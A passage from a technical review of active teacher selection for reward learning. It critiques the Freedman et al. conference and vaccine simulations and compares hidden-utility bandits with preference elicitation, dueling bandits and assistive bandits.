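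*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes an experiment in which the annotators are three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and glm-4-9b-chat. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups. The learner chose 5,000 of 32,000 comparisons and which model should judge each one. Again, choosing both the comparisons and the annotators gave the most accurate reward model. But the researchers required each model's five β values to add up to 10, so all three had the same average reliability. The experiment could therefore show the benefit of matching models to topics, but not of choosing a strong annotator over a weak one, which is usually the issue when deciding between a person and a model.

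That choice depends on price. As a rough example, suppose that on a typical comparison a person is right 80% of the time and a model 70%. By the measures above, the person's answer gives about 2.0 times as much information about the size of the gap and 2.5 times as much evidence about the order. The model is then better value if its answer costs less than half as much as the person's, or less than two-fifths as much if only the order matters.

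Comparing teachers means counting the agent's time as well as each teacher's fee. In the conference example, a question uses up a day worth about 5.8, whoever answers it. If the person charges 1 and the model is free, the total is 6.8 for the person and 5.8 for the model, and the person is much better value. If the model could answer without delaying the day's recommendation, its total would be zero, and the system should ask it first. The calculation assumes that every answer is a fresh draw. If a model always gives the same answer to the same pair, asking it again adds nothing, and the system can't learn the size of the gap by counting the model's mistakes on that pair.

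## What have the simulations shown?

Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on two simulated problems. It earned more reward than every alternative they tried at recommending conferences. In the vaccine problem, it found the best vaccine but earned slightly less reward than an agent that chose at random and never tested anybody. The conference result is less impressive than it looks, because the main competitors had to learn from a professor whose feedback was barely better than chance.

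### The recommendation experiment

The first experiment used 20 versions of the conference problem, each with its own utilities and its own mix of papers at each conference. In every version the first conference was the best, and no conference offered only one type of paper. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and asking one used up a day but had no other penalty. Each agent played each version 25 times, with 1,000 days per run and a discount factor of 0.99.

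The simulations compared active teacher selection with five alternatives. One, called Random, picked any of the six actions at random, and another, Random Arms, recommended a random conference every day. The other three used the naive algorithm described earlier, with 50, 100 or 200 days of random exploration. These three learned only from Professor 2, whose β is 0.01.

Active teacher selection earned the highest discounted reward and produced the most accurate estimates of the utilities and the conferences' values. It asked fewer questions than the naive agents at the start, but kept asking occasionally throughout the 1,000 days. It recommended the best conference about as often as the naive agents that explored for 100 or 200 days.

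Freedman and colleagues say that the active and naive agents all identified the best conference "in expectation", recommending it about three times as often as Random and twice as often as Random Arms. Random picks the best conference one day in six and Random Arms one day in three, so the agents' rate would be about 50% by the first comparison and 67% by the second. These agents therefore seem to have missed the best conference on a third to a half of days.

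In a further test of the planner, rollouts that always pull the best arm under the current belief did better than either kind of random rollout, as the oracle example suggests. The researchers also charged the agent 1, 2 and 3 for the three professors' answers, then scaled these fees up. As fees rose, the agent asked less often and took longer to find the best conference, and its reward fell slightly. This behaviour is sensible, but the experiment hardly tests whether the agent can trade accuracy against price, because only Professor 3 is worth paying.

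### How weak were the competitors?

Professor 2 is right only 51.7% of the time even when one paper type is worth 7 more than another. An agent that explores for 200 days asks about 100 questions, or 33 per pair of paper types. If Professor 2 answers all of them, the standard error of each estimated gap is about 35, five times the largest true gap of 7. In the original conference example, such an agent would have roughly a 40% chance of settling on ICLR, compared with 33% if it chose at random.

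The reported success rate of 50% to 67% is therefore hard to explain. Some of the 20 versions may have been easier than the original example, or the naive agents may have had better information than the paper describes.

Exploring for so long also reduced the naive agents' total reward. With γ at 0.99, the first 200 days carry 87% of the total weight, and a naive agent spends about half of those days asking questions. The table shows what each strategy would earn in the original example if the naive agents always chose correctly after exploring.

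| Strategy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Recommend ICLR from the start | 660 |
| Random Arms | 513 |
| Naive, exploring for 50 days | At most 501 |
| Naive, exploring for 100 days | At most 404 |
| Naive, exploring for 200 days | At most 311 |
| Random | 257 |

Even if they chose perfectly afterwards, all three naive agents would earn less discounted reward than Random Arms, which recommends conferences at random and learns nothing. Beating the naive agents on this measure is therefore not much of an achievement, but active teacher selection also beat Random Arms.

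Freedman and colleagues chose the naive agents to represent standard RLHF, which learns from a fixed batch of comparisons. They attribute the difference in performance to the active agent's ability to decide when to ask. But the active agent also had access to a far better professor and used Bayes' rule instead of the naive formula, so the experiment can't show how much each of these three advantages contributed.

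A fairer competitor would ask Professor 3 a few questions and then stop. To rank three paper types, it needs to compare the best with the middle one and the middle one with the worst. With random pairs this takes 4.5 questions on average. Suppose it asks five questions and then recommends a single conference. It would earn about 628 if it chose ICLR and 533 if it chose ICML, so even the second-best choice would beat Random Arms. (It would also have to learn each conference's mix of papers, but it could do that while making recommendations.)

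The naive algorithm couldn't have used Professor 3, because unanimous answers make the algorithm's estimated gaps infinite. A learner using Bayes' rule wouldn't have this problem. Freedman and colleagues discuss two earlier methods that would also have been useful comparisons, but they didn't run either. One always asks the most rational teacher, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did, and the other is the greedy rule from *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*.

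### What did the agent learn from its teachers?

The experiment doesn't show that an agent can benefit from a noisy teacher's mistakes. Professor 3 makes almost no mistakes, and Professor 2 would need far more than 1,000 days to reveal the size of a gap.

The active agent's estimates could still be fairly accurate because it started with a list of possible utilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the three utilities could be any different whole numbers from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Before asking anything, the agent's best estimate for each type is 4.5. Once it knows the order, its best estimates are 6.75, 4.5 and 2.25. Learning the order alone therefore reduces the distance between the estimates and the true values of 8, 5 and 1 from 5.0 to 1.8.

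ICLR also scores higher on these estimates, by 5.85 to 4.95, which happens to be right. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the agent would still choose ICLR and be wrong, and none of the three professors could correct the mistake in time.

The naive agents were inaccurate because their estimates had standard errors of about 35 and nothing kept those estimates within the known range. They would often conclude that a paper type was worth 40 or more, so guessing 4.5 for every type would usually have been closer.

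Freedman and colleagues see an advantage in the active agent continuing to ask questions, because the naive agents stop learning after their exploration period. But once the agent knows the order, more answers from these professors are nearly worthless. Some of the later questions may be planning errors, which are likely when two actions have similar values and the planner estimates both from a limited number of simulations.

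### Choosing the teacher

The agent consistently earned more under specific selection, in which it chooses the professor, than under general selection, in which a random professor answers. Under general selection, it pulled all the arms about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

Under general selection, two thirds of the questions go to professors who are almost useless, so a large difference is not surprising. Real annotators vary much less, and choosing among them made little difference by itself in the PRISM experiment.

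Still, general selection did worse than it should have. A randomly chosen professor prefers application papers to benchmark papers about 67% of the time, so a majority of around 20 answers would usually be right. An agent with 1,000 days should be able to learn the order of all three types, but it must allow for most answers being nearly random. Freedman and colleagues don't say what reliability the agent assigns to an anonymous answer. If it used the average β of the three professors, about 16.7, it would have treated every answer as practically certain to be right when about a third were wrong, which could explain its poor performance.

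The result also weakens the claim that deciding when to ask is useful in itself. The agent under general selection could decide when to ask but typically failed to find the best conference, while the naive agents, which asked on a fixed schedule, reportedly found it. Most of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from being able to ask Professor 3.

### The vaccine experiment

In the second experiment, the items are a patient's symptoms, with utilities of 8 for no symptoms, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine. Freedman and colleagues invented the distribution of symptoms for each arm, and gave lower utilities to symptoms that were more likely to indicate COVID-19.

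| Arm | No symptoms | Cough | Fever | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.0 |

The teachers are three kinds of COVID-19 test. The researchers priced a symptom survey at $1.20, which is ten minutes' pay at the US federal minimum wage, and used median prices of $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test. They say they multiplied these prices by 0.05, but the printed costs of 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31 match a multiplier of 0.005.

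The β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 come from published studies of the tests' sensitivity. The survey's value comes from *Using survey data to estimate the impact of the omicron variant* (2023), in which Rufino, Baquero and colleagues trained a program to recognise infections from reported symptoms, using data from people who had recently taken a test and knew the result.

The antigen test's sensitivity depends heavily on when patients take it. A published correction to the source study, *Error in Results, Discussion, and Table* (2021), gives a sensitivity of 96.2%. According to NCRC's *Validation of an At-Home Direct Antigen Rapid Test for COVID-19*, a summary from Johns Hopkins University, this applies to the first three days of symptoms. The researchers' formula would convert 96.2% to a β of about 3.2, higher than the PCR test's 2.54. Their β of 1.32 for the antigen test corresponds to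 a sensitivity of 79%, so they must have used a lower figure. The 96.2% was also measured against PCR results, so it isn't evidence that the antigen test is better than the PCR test.

The experiment again consisted of 25 runs of 1,000 steps, but used only one version of the problem. The agent considered a finer range of utilities and mixes, which gave it five times as many possible states as in the conference problem.

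### Why did random choice earn more?

Active teacher selection identified Vaccine A as the best option. The naive agents did too, but they ran too many tests and earned less. Random Arms earned slightly more than active teacher selection but did not learn which vaccine was best.

Freedman and colleagues give the trial two goals, finding the most effective vaccine and reducing infections along the way, and say that only active teacher selection achieved both. However, the agent's objective contains only its discounted reward, and Random Arms earned the highest discounted reward even though it gave a third of its patients no vaccine.

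They suggest that Random Arms did well because it avoided high testing costs. But at the printed costs, the fees can't be the main reason. A random choice of arm is worth 6.1 on average, about 20 times the fee for a PCR test, so nearly all of what the agent loses by testing is the turn. If the simulation instead multiplied prices by 0.05, the fee would be 3.1, still only half the value of the turn.

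A Bayes-optimal agent can do worse than random choice on a single problem, because it maximises its average reward over all the problems it considers possible. So this one loss doesn't prove that the agent planned badly, but an agent with a simple plan would have done better here. It would run PCR tests until it knew the order of the symptoms, try each arm on ten patients, and then keep using the arm that left the most patients without symptoms. With the printed β values, a PCR result is right at least 99.8% of the time, so the tests would take 4.5 turns on average. This agent would choose Vaccine A more than nine times in ten and earn about 670, compared with 608 for Random Arms.

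The discount factor also makes finding the best vaccine less valuable than it would be in a real trial. With γ at 0.99, the 500th patient counts for less than 1% as much as the first, and people vaccinated after the trial count for almost nothing. If γ were 0.999, the simple plan would earn about 20% more than Random Arms instead of 10% more. A designer who cares about future patients should include them in the objective, by raising γ or adding a separate reward for identifying the best vaccine.

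The simulation is also a poor guide to running a trial. A real test examines one patient and gives a positive or negative result. The simulated test compares two symptoms and identifies the better one, and a cough is worth 3 whether or not the patient has COVID-19. The simulation also keeps the vaccines' effects fixed. Rufino and colleagues estimated that the efficacy of two doses against infection in South Africa fell from 0.81 in August and September 2021 to 0.30 in December, after the Omicron variant replaced Delta. An agent that assumed fixed effects would average old and new results and could be slow to detect such a change.

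### Simulated teachers

Both experiments used only simulated teachers. The professors and tests followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, the agent knew their β values, and each answer was drawn independently. The experiments therefore test how well the agent plans when its assumptions about its teachers are true, but not whether those assumptions are true of people. This is a reasonable first test of a planner, since a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work with real annotators. But success here can't show that an agent could infer utilities from the mistakes of a real professor, who may give the same wrong answer every time.

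### Could the method handle a language model?

Both problems have three items and three arms, and the agent chooses from a finite list of possible utilities and mixes. Freedman and colleagues kept the problems small so that the agent could update its beliefs precisely and any differences in performance would come from how it used its teachers.

The list of possible states grows very quickly with the number of items. Suppose each utility can take ten values and each arm's mix can vary in steps of 10%. With three items and three arms, there are about 290 million possible states. With ten items and the same three arms, there are about 8 × 10²⁴. The planner doesn't have to examine every state, because it samples from the belief, but its samples need to include a state close to the true one.

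A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, so a table can't list a utility for each one. Developers instead use a neural reward model, which can score answers that nobody has compared. The agent would then need a belief about the network's weights, of which there may be billions. Exact Bayesian updates are impossible at that size, so Freedman and colleagues suggest two approximations.

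The first is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Where their scores differ, the agent is uncertain. Suppose six of ten models score one answer 2 points above another, and the other four score it 1 point below. If a teacher with β = 1 prefers the first answer, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the six models from 60% to 83%. Reweighting takes little compute, but it can't help if all ten models are wrong in the same way. After many answers, nearly all the weight may also fall on one model, and the developers would then have to train new ones.

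The second is a Laplace approximation. The developers train one reward model and then measure how quickly its fit to the data worsens as they change the weights. Weights that they can change a lot without harming the fit are uncertain. This gives a bell-shaped belief about the weights, centred on their trained values. A full calculation involves every pair of weights, so it is usually practical only for part of the network, such as the last layer.

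Planning would be harder still, because the planner would have to work out how each possible answer would change the language model's behaviour. That could take another training run, whereas the equivalent step in the conference problem is choosing the best of three arms. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that in the problems they tested, learning the utilities is harder than acting on them, while both are difficult in fine-tuning a language model.

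Developers could more easily adopt part of the method, such as choosing which comparisons to pay for. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton argue that a good set of comparisons for a neural reward model should cover many kinds of answers and favour pairs with moderate differences in reward. The second recommendation fits the earlier calculation of how much an answer reveals. If a reward is a weight multiplied by a feature of the answer, a teacher's choice reveals most about the weight when βΔ is about 2.4. These recommendations help developers choose questions, but not decide whether to ask one.

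## How does the model relate to preference elicitation and dueling bandits?

Preference elicitation is the study of how to question people about their preferences when the answers will guide a decision, such as which medical test a patient should have. Decision theorists worked on this long before anyone trained a reward model, and their classic question, the standard gamble, dates from the 1940s. A person chooses between getting one outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth p, so someone who is indifferent when p is 0.7 values the certain outcome at 0.7.

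A choice involving a gamble can show how much better one outcome is than another without relying on mistakes in people's choices. In the earlier oracle example, the conference system knew everything except whether application papers were worth 8 or 6. Suppose it asks Professor 3 to choose between a benchmark paper, worth 5, and a gamble with a 75% chance of an application paper and a 25% chance of a theory paper. If application papers are worth 8, the gamble is worth 6.25 and the professor takes it. If they are worth 6, the gamble is worth 4.75 and the professor takes the benchmark paper. The value of an application paper that would make the professor indifferent here would also make ICLR and ICML equally good, so the answer also shows which conference to recommend.

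One question to Professor 3 would therefore replace the oracle, if the Boltzmann formula applies to gambles as it does to papers. But teachers in a hidden-utility bandit only compare single items, so the system can't ask this question.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Finding a person's indifference point for every outcome takes a long interview. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) shorten the interview by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions a new person might have. They estimate the prior from people who have already completed the full interview.

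Their example is prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Two tests were available, and both raised the risk of miscarriage. One was more accurate and could be done earlier in pregnancy, but it raised the risk more. The best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, yet the usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

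The method asks whichever question has the highest value of information. For a question q with possible answers r, and a choice among decisions d, this is

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\max_d \text{EU}(d \mid r) \;-\; \max_d \text{EU}(d)$$

where EU is expected utility under the current belief. As in the oracle example, this is the expected gain from hearing the answer before recommending something. After each answer, the system updates its belief and calculates the values again. It may ask about a different outcome each time, instead of pursuing one outcome until it finds the indifference point.

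A gamble can use any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable probability to ask about for each outcome is one at which two strategies are equally good. The 75% gamble uses such a probability.

In the simplest version of elicitation, the system stops when no question has a benefit greater than the penalty for asking it. The system built by Chajewska and colleagues has no such penalty and stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold. This loss equals the value of perfect information, so it stops when even complete knowledge of the woman's preferences would improve the recommendation very little.

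They tested the method on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, in a model with 108 outcomes, using four fifths of the women to estimate the prior and the rest to test the method. With the looser of two thresholds, the method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average shortfall was 0.001 to 0.015. For a few women, the shortfall was much larger, up to 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one.

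These are small numbers of questions for 108 outcomes, but the answers came from the recorded utility functions, so they were always consistent. The system also treated each answer as certainly true. Chajewska and colleagues say that many people answer such questions inconsistently, even after training. But people make the most mistakes near the indifference point, and the system's questions were usually well away from it.

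### Elicitation as a POMDP

Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) models elicitation as the same kind of planning problem that Freedman and colleagues use. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are questions and decisions. A question carries a penalty and returns an answer that may be wrong, while a decision earns its expected utility and ends the process.

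Boutilier used a POMDP mainly because a system may need several answers before any of them becomes useful. In one example, six outcomes form a ring and a seventh is a safe outcome worth about 0.75. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system doesn't know which two the user likes. Six of the seven decisions each give one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and the seventh always gives the safe outcome.

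If the system asks nothing, it should choose the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75, because each of the other decisions is worth only 0.35 on average. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, two pairs are still possible, and betting on one of them is worth (0.95 + 0.50)/2, or 0.725, which is still less than the safe outcome. If the user doesn't like the outcome, the system knows even less about which pair is right. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has zero value on its own. But two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the result from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, which comes to about 0.05 on average, ignoring discounting and wrong answers.

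The system of Chajewska and colleagues would keep asking questions here as long as its threshold was below the expected loss of 0.20, but it would have no basis for choosing among them, since they all score zero. Boutilier says that their approach would ask nothing, but that is true of a slightly different rule, which stops when no question has positive value.

Boutilier solved the planning problem in advance by training a function to estimate the value of each question under any belief. Most of the training took 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with four outcomes, and the system could then choose an action in a few hundredths of a second. The estimates were rough, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. The planner used by Freedman and colleagues instead searches from the current belief each time the agent has to act.

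The table compares the two models.

| | Boutilier's elicitation problem | Hidden-utility bandit |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The user's utilities | The utilities and each arm's mix of items |
| Who answers | One user | Several teachers with different reliability and cost |
| What the agent can ask | Whether an outcome is better than a gamble with any odds | Which of two randomly chosen items is better |
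| When answers are wrong | At a fixed rate | More often when the items are close in utility |
| What happens after a decision | The process ends | The agent can ask or act again |

Acting between questions is useful when the agent doesn't know the arms' mixes. As explained earlier, an agent that knows every arm's mix should ask all its questions before its first pull and none afterwards, so it can treat that pull as a final decision worth the arm's expected utility divided by 1 − γ. With known mixes and a single teacher, a hidden-utility bandit is therefore an elicitation problem like Boutilier's, with different questions and a different model of errors.

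Freedman and colleagues don't discuss preference elicitation in their related work, and they say the teacher selection problem had no existing solutions. That may be true of choosing among teachers while also acting, but the idea of planning questions in a POMDP with a fixed hidden utility function was already more than twenty years old.

The two models also differ in how the system learns the size of a utility gap. Boutilier's user errs at the same rate however close the options are, so the system learns the gap by changing the odds of the gamble instead of counting mistakes. A constant error rate is probably less realistic than the Boltzmann formula, but a system that can offer gambles doesn't need mistakes to follow a formula as long as the answers are usually right.

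### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms on each turn and sees only which one won. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) describes a company that installs a search engine for a new customer and must choose among K ways of ranking results. Users can't easily rate a ranking on an absolute scale, but the search engine can mix the results of two rankings on one page and see which ranking's results they click. Each search then serves a user and also compares two arms.

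Suppose the conference system showed the student one paper from each of two conferences every day, and the student, who never makes mistakes, said which was more relevant. If ties count as half a win, ICLR would beat ICML 72% of the time and AAAI 78% of the time.

Yue and colleagues measure regret on the arms the learner compares. An arm's regret is the probability that the best arm would beat it, minus one half, which is 0.22 for ICML and 0.28 for AAAI. Strong regret is the sum of the two arms' regrets, and weak regret is the smaller of the two.

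| Conferences compared | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| ICML and AAAI | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ICLR and AAAI | 0.28 | 0 |
| ICLR and ICLR | 0 | 0 |

Weak regret suits a system whose user can ignore the worse option. Comparing ICLR with itself has no regret of either kind, but it gives the learner no information.

These numbers depend only on which papers the student prefers, and not on how much. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICLR would still win 72% of its comparisons with ICML, even though ICML would then be the better conference by 0.2 per paper. A dueling bandit would settle on ICLR in both cases. It looks for the arm that wins most often, which may not be the arm with the highest average utility. (If the student were noisy, the percentages would change with the gaps, but the learner would still be looking for the arm that wins.)

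Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works in rounds:

1. It picks a candidate arm at random and compares it with every remaining arm in turn.
2. It drops any arm that it is confident is worse than the candidate.
3. If it becomes confident that some arm beats the candidate, that arm becomes the new candidate and another round begins.
4. When only one arm is left, it compares that arm with itself on every remaining turn.

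Suppose the best arm beats the second-best with probability ½ + ε. Telling them apart over T turns takes on the order of (1/ε²) log T comparisons. Each comparison adds about ε of regret, so the total regret is on the order of (1/ε) log T. With K arms, an improved version of the algorithm has an expected regret on the order of (K/ε) log T, and Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Because the regret grows with the logarithm of T, going from a thousand turns to a million only doubles it.

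Later researchers have weakened the assumptions and improved some rates. Yue and colleagues assume that the arms have a consistent order. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, require only that one arm beats all the others and that no two arms are tied, so the losing arms may beat each other in a circle. They count a regret of 1 for each turn on which the learner doesn't use the best arm. For a fixed gap, strong regret then grows with N log T, where N is the number of arms. Total weak regret is proportional to N however long the learner continues, because the learner can keep the likely best arm on one side of every comparison while testing challengers on the other.

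*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers learners that can compare more than two arms at once. If preferences are fixed, its algorithm has regret on the order of the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ over the losing arms, where Δᵢ is arm i's gap from the winner. If an adversary can change the preferences every turn, the same algorithm's regret grows with √(KT).

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) measures regret in utility. Regret on each turn is the utility of the best available item minus the average utility of the two items shown. If an item's utility is a weighted sum of d features, total regret over T turns grows roughly as d√T. This measure is closer to the one in a hidden-utility bandit because large mistakes count for more than small ones. However, the learner's reward still comes from the items it compares.

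### Why the rates don't carry over

A dueling bandit loses very little by comparing two good arms, because the user gets something good either way. In a hidden-utility bandit, a question uses up a whole turn, so the conference system loses as much by comparing the two best paper types as by comparing the two worst.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the rates. Suppose two arms differ by ε, and ignore constants and logarithms. Finding out which is better takes about 1/ε² comparisons. A dueling bandit loses about ε on each, or 1/ε in total. If it never finds out, it could lose up to εT. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, at ε = 1/√T, where the loss is about √T. If each question instead incurs a fixed loss, the total loss from finding out is about 1/ε². This equals εT at ε = 1/T^(1/3), where the loss is about T^(2/3), the same rate as for the earlier agent that incurs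 a loss to observe its payoff.

The dueling learner also chooses which arms to compare, so it can soon drop most of the bad ones. Interleaved Filter, for example, compares a few arms many times and the rest rarely. The agent in a hidden-utility bandit can't focus its comparisons this way because its pairs are random. It also compares items rather than arms, so it may need to know how much the items differ in utility as well as how they rank.

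A learner in a dueling bandit also never needs to know the overall level of utility, which does matter in a hidden-utility bandit. Deb and colleagues faced a similar problem when they required their learner to stay close to the performance of a trusted existing system. Algorithms for ordinary bandits do this by tracking how much utility they have earned, but comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Deb and colleagues show that reusing one such algorithm's safety test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to T, even if the learner knows the exact utility of the trusted system's choices.

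Their solution is to score each item by the probability that it would beat the best available one, which depends only on differences. When the learner can't be sure that a risky pair is acceptable, it pairs the trusted system's choice with another item it needs to learn about. The user gets at least one acceptable option, and the learner still gets a useful comparison. An agent in a hidden-utility bandit can't combine safety and learning this way, because it can't show the student a paper and ask a question on the same turn.

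Finally, all these rates describe what happens as T grows, but Freedman and colleagues' agent discounts the future so heavily that turns after the first few hundred hardly count.

### Payoffs that the learner doesn't see

Dueling bandits and hidden-utility bandits both resemble partial monitoring, a general framework for learners whose feedback may not reveal what they earned. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) describes a game in which the learner chooses an action on each turn while an opponent chooses an outcome. Krueger and colleagues list four classes, according to how worst-case regret grows over n turns: trivial (none), easy (√n), hard (n^(2/3)) and hopeless (n). *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) proves that dueling bandits with yes-or-no payoffs are easy. In the notation of *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential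 Decision-Making* (2023), the learner earns the sum of two arms' rewards and observes their difference, so good actions can also be informative. A bandit is hard if the learner must give up some reward to see what an action earned, because taking the same action without looking always earns more. By this reasoning, a hidden-utility bandit would be hard if it had a useful teacher, and hopeless if every teacher answered at random.

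In reinforcement learning with paid reward observations, the agent can pay to see the reward for the action it is taking. It gets a number instead of a comparison, so it learns directly how much better one action is than another. Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent can learn for free how its actions change the world, and should sometimes do this first so that it can ask better questions later. The agent also shouldn't pay to learn about situations it can't avoid, such as the opening position in chess, since knowing their reward wouldn't change what it does. A monitored Markov decision process makes observation part of the environment. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), for example, the agent may have to walk to a button and press it to switch monitoring on, and then pay while it stays on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a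 human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task hasn't changed. If it has tried an action often enough without ever seeing the reward, it assumes the worst and avoids that action. This situation doesn't arise in a hidden-utility bandit because the teachers are always available.

### Choosing better questions

Freedman and colleagues choose questions at random, but other researchers have continued to work on how to choose them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn a task from demonstrations and then ask about what the demonstrations left unclear. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot could wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter, and would then have to use its first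 few questions to correct the mistake.

Merker and colleagues' robot first sorts the features of the task into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well. It discards what it learned about features that the person seems to have neglected, and starts over on those. It assumes a weight near zero for features that look irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, based on a language model's estimate of how likely each one is to matter. The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually two movements that differ in the neglected features.

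The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes where the person neglected one or two of four relevant features. They compared it with a standard method that chooses questions by the same rule but treats all the demonstrations as equally reliable. They measured the true reward of the movements that the robot rated highest. The new method's largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the person had neglected two features. Its average advantage over all 20 settings was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

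The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that. Twelve people tried four versions of the system, which differed in whether they used the new starting belief and whether they gave explanations. Participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more than using either alone. People also found the questions easier to answer with explanations, although they didn't significantly prefer the versions that had them.

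The study made the robot's job easier by giving it the correct list of neglected features. The researchers also told the participants what the robot should do and showed them three good examples, so the robot was recovering a goal that everyone had been given rather than each person's own preferences. In the simulations, where the robot had to find the neglected features itself, it sometimes mistakenly discarded good information and then needed several questions to recover it.

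When the person had neglected only one feature, the simulated explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance declined after more questions. Answers that cover only distance from people can't show how to weigh it against distance from the laptop.

Merker and colleagues also mention MAPLE, a 2025 system by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein that uses language models to select questions and make them easier to answer.

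*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* says that its method for choosing teachers would combine easily with existing methods for choosing questions. In a hidden-utility bandit, combining them would take little extra planning. Choosing the pair as well as the professor would give the conference system more actions, but each question would have only two possible results instead of six, so there would still be 27 combinations of action and observation per step. With unlimited planning time, the agent would do at least as well as before, since it could always pick pairs at random.

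The best question also depends on who answers it. In the oracle example, the 75% gamble is best for Professor 3, but for the professor with β = 0.5, a plain comparison of application papers with benchmark papers is better. The comparison would take about 54 answers to settle the choice between ICLR and ICML with 95% confidence, while the gamble would take about 77.

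## What if people are still learning what they want?

The professors in the conference example already know which papers are useful to the student. If the system asks the student instead, a student who has never read a theory paper can only guess how useful one would be, and will probably repeat the guess if asked again. After reading a few, they can give a better answer. But what they read depends on what the system recommends, and a system that recommends ICML every day will never show them a theory paper.

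Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, define two problems of this kind. In the inverse bandit, a person plays an ordinary bandit and sees every reward. An observer sees only which arms the person pulls, and tries to work out what the arms are worth. In the assistive bandit, a robot acts as well. Each turn has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, using what they remember of earlier arms and rewards.
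2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what the reward was. The robot doesn't see the reward.

One of their examples is a robot that helps someone organise a desk. The person can only find out whether an arrangement suits them by working with it, and the robot can try arrangements that the person would never have thought of.

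In a hidden-utility bandit, the agent gives up a turn to ask a question, and its teachers' knowledge never changes. The robot in an assistive bandit gets a suggestion every turn without giving anything up, but the suggestion is only as good as the person's experience so far. The robot's problem is still a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes the person's beliefs, which change whenever the robot pulls an arm. The robot may therefore pull an arm just so the person can learn about it and make better suggestions later.

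### When the robot can help

Helping is easy if the person already knows what they want and only makes random mistakes. Suppose the student knows all three conferences and each day suggests ICLR with probability 0.6, ICML with probability 0.3 and AAAI with probability 0.1. The robot can simply choose whichever conference the student has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret is then at most

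$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

where μ is an arm's average reward, f is how often the person suggests it, and the star marks the best arm. With expected values of 6.6, 5.6 and 3.2, the bound is about 36. The robot loses no more than this on average, however many days it continues. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns.

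A person who is still learning is harder to help, but Chan and colleagues show that a robot can still help if the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other. The robot has to explore on the person's behalf. For example, it could explore on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in rotation, and pull the person's most frequent suggestion on all the remaining turns. It would then explore on 100 of the first 10,000 turns and 1,000 of the first million. Every arm eventually gets as many pulls as the person needs to judge it, while exploration takes up a shrinking share of the turns. The average loss per turn therefore goes to zero, a property called consistency. This is a fairly weak guarantee, since the total loss can still grow without limit.

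The robot can fail if it treats someone who is still learning what they want as someone who already knows. Suppose a student knows that a familiar conference offers a useful paper half the time, but doesn't know that a new one does so 80% of the time. The student tries the new conference once, then always suggests whichever conference has the higher average so far. There is a 20% chance that the first paper is useless and the student gives up on the new conference. A robot that follows the student's most frequent suggestion soon gives up on it too, and from then on they lose an average of 0.3 useful papers a day. Since this happens at least 20% of the time, the average loss is at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 useful papers a day.

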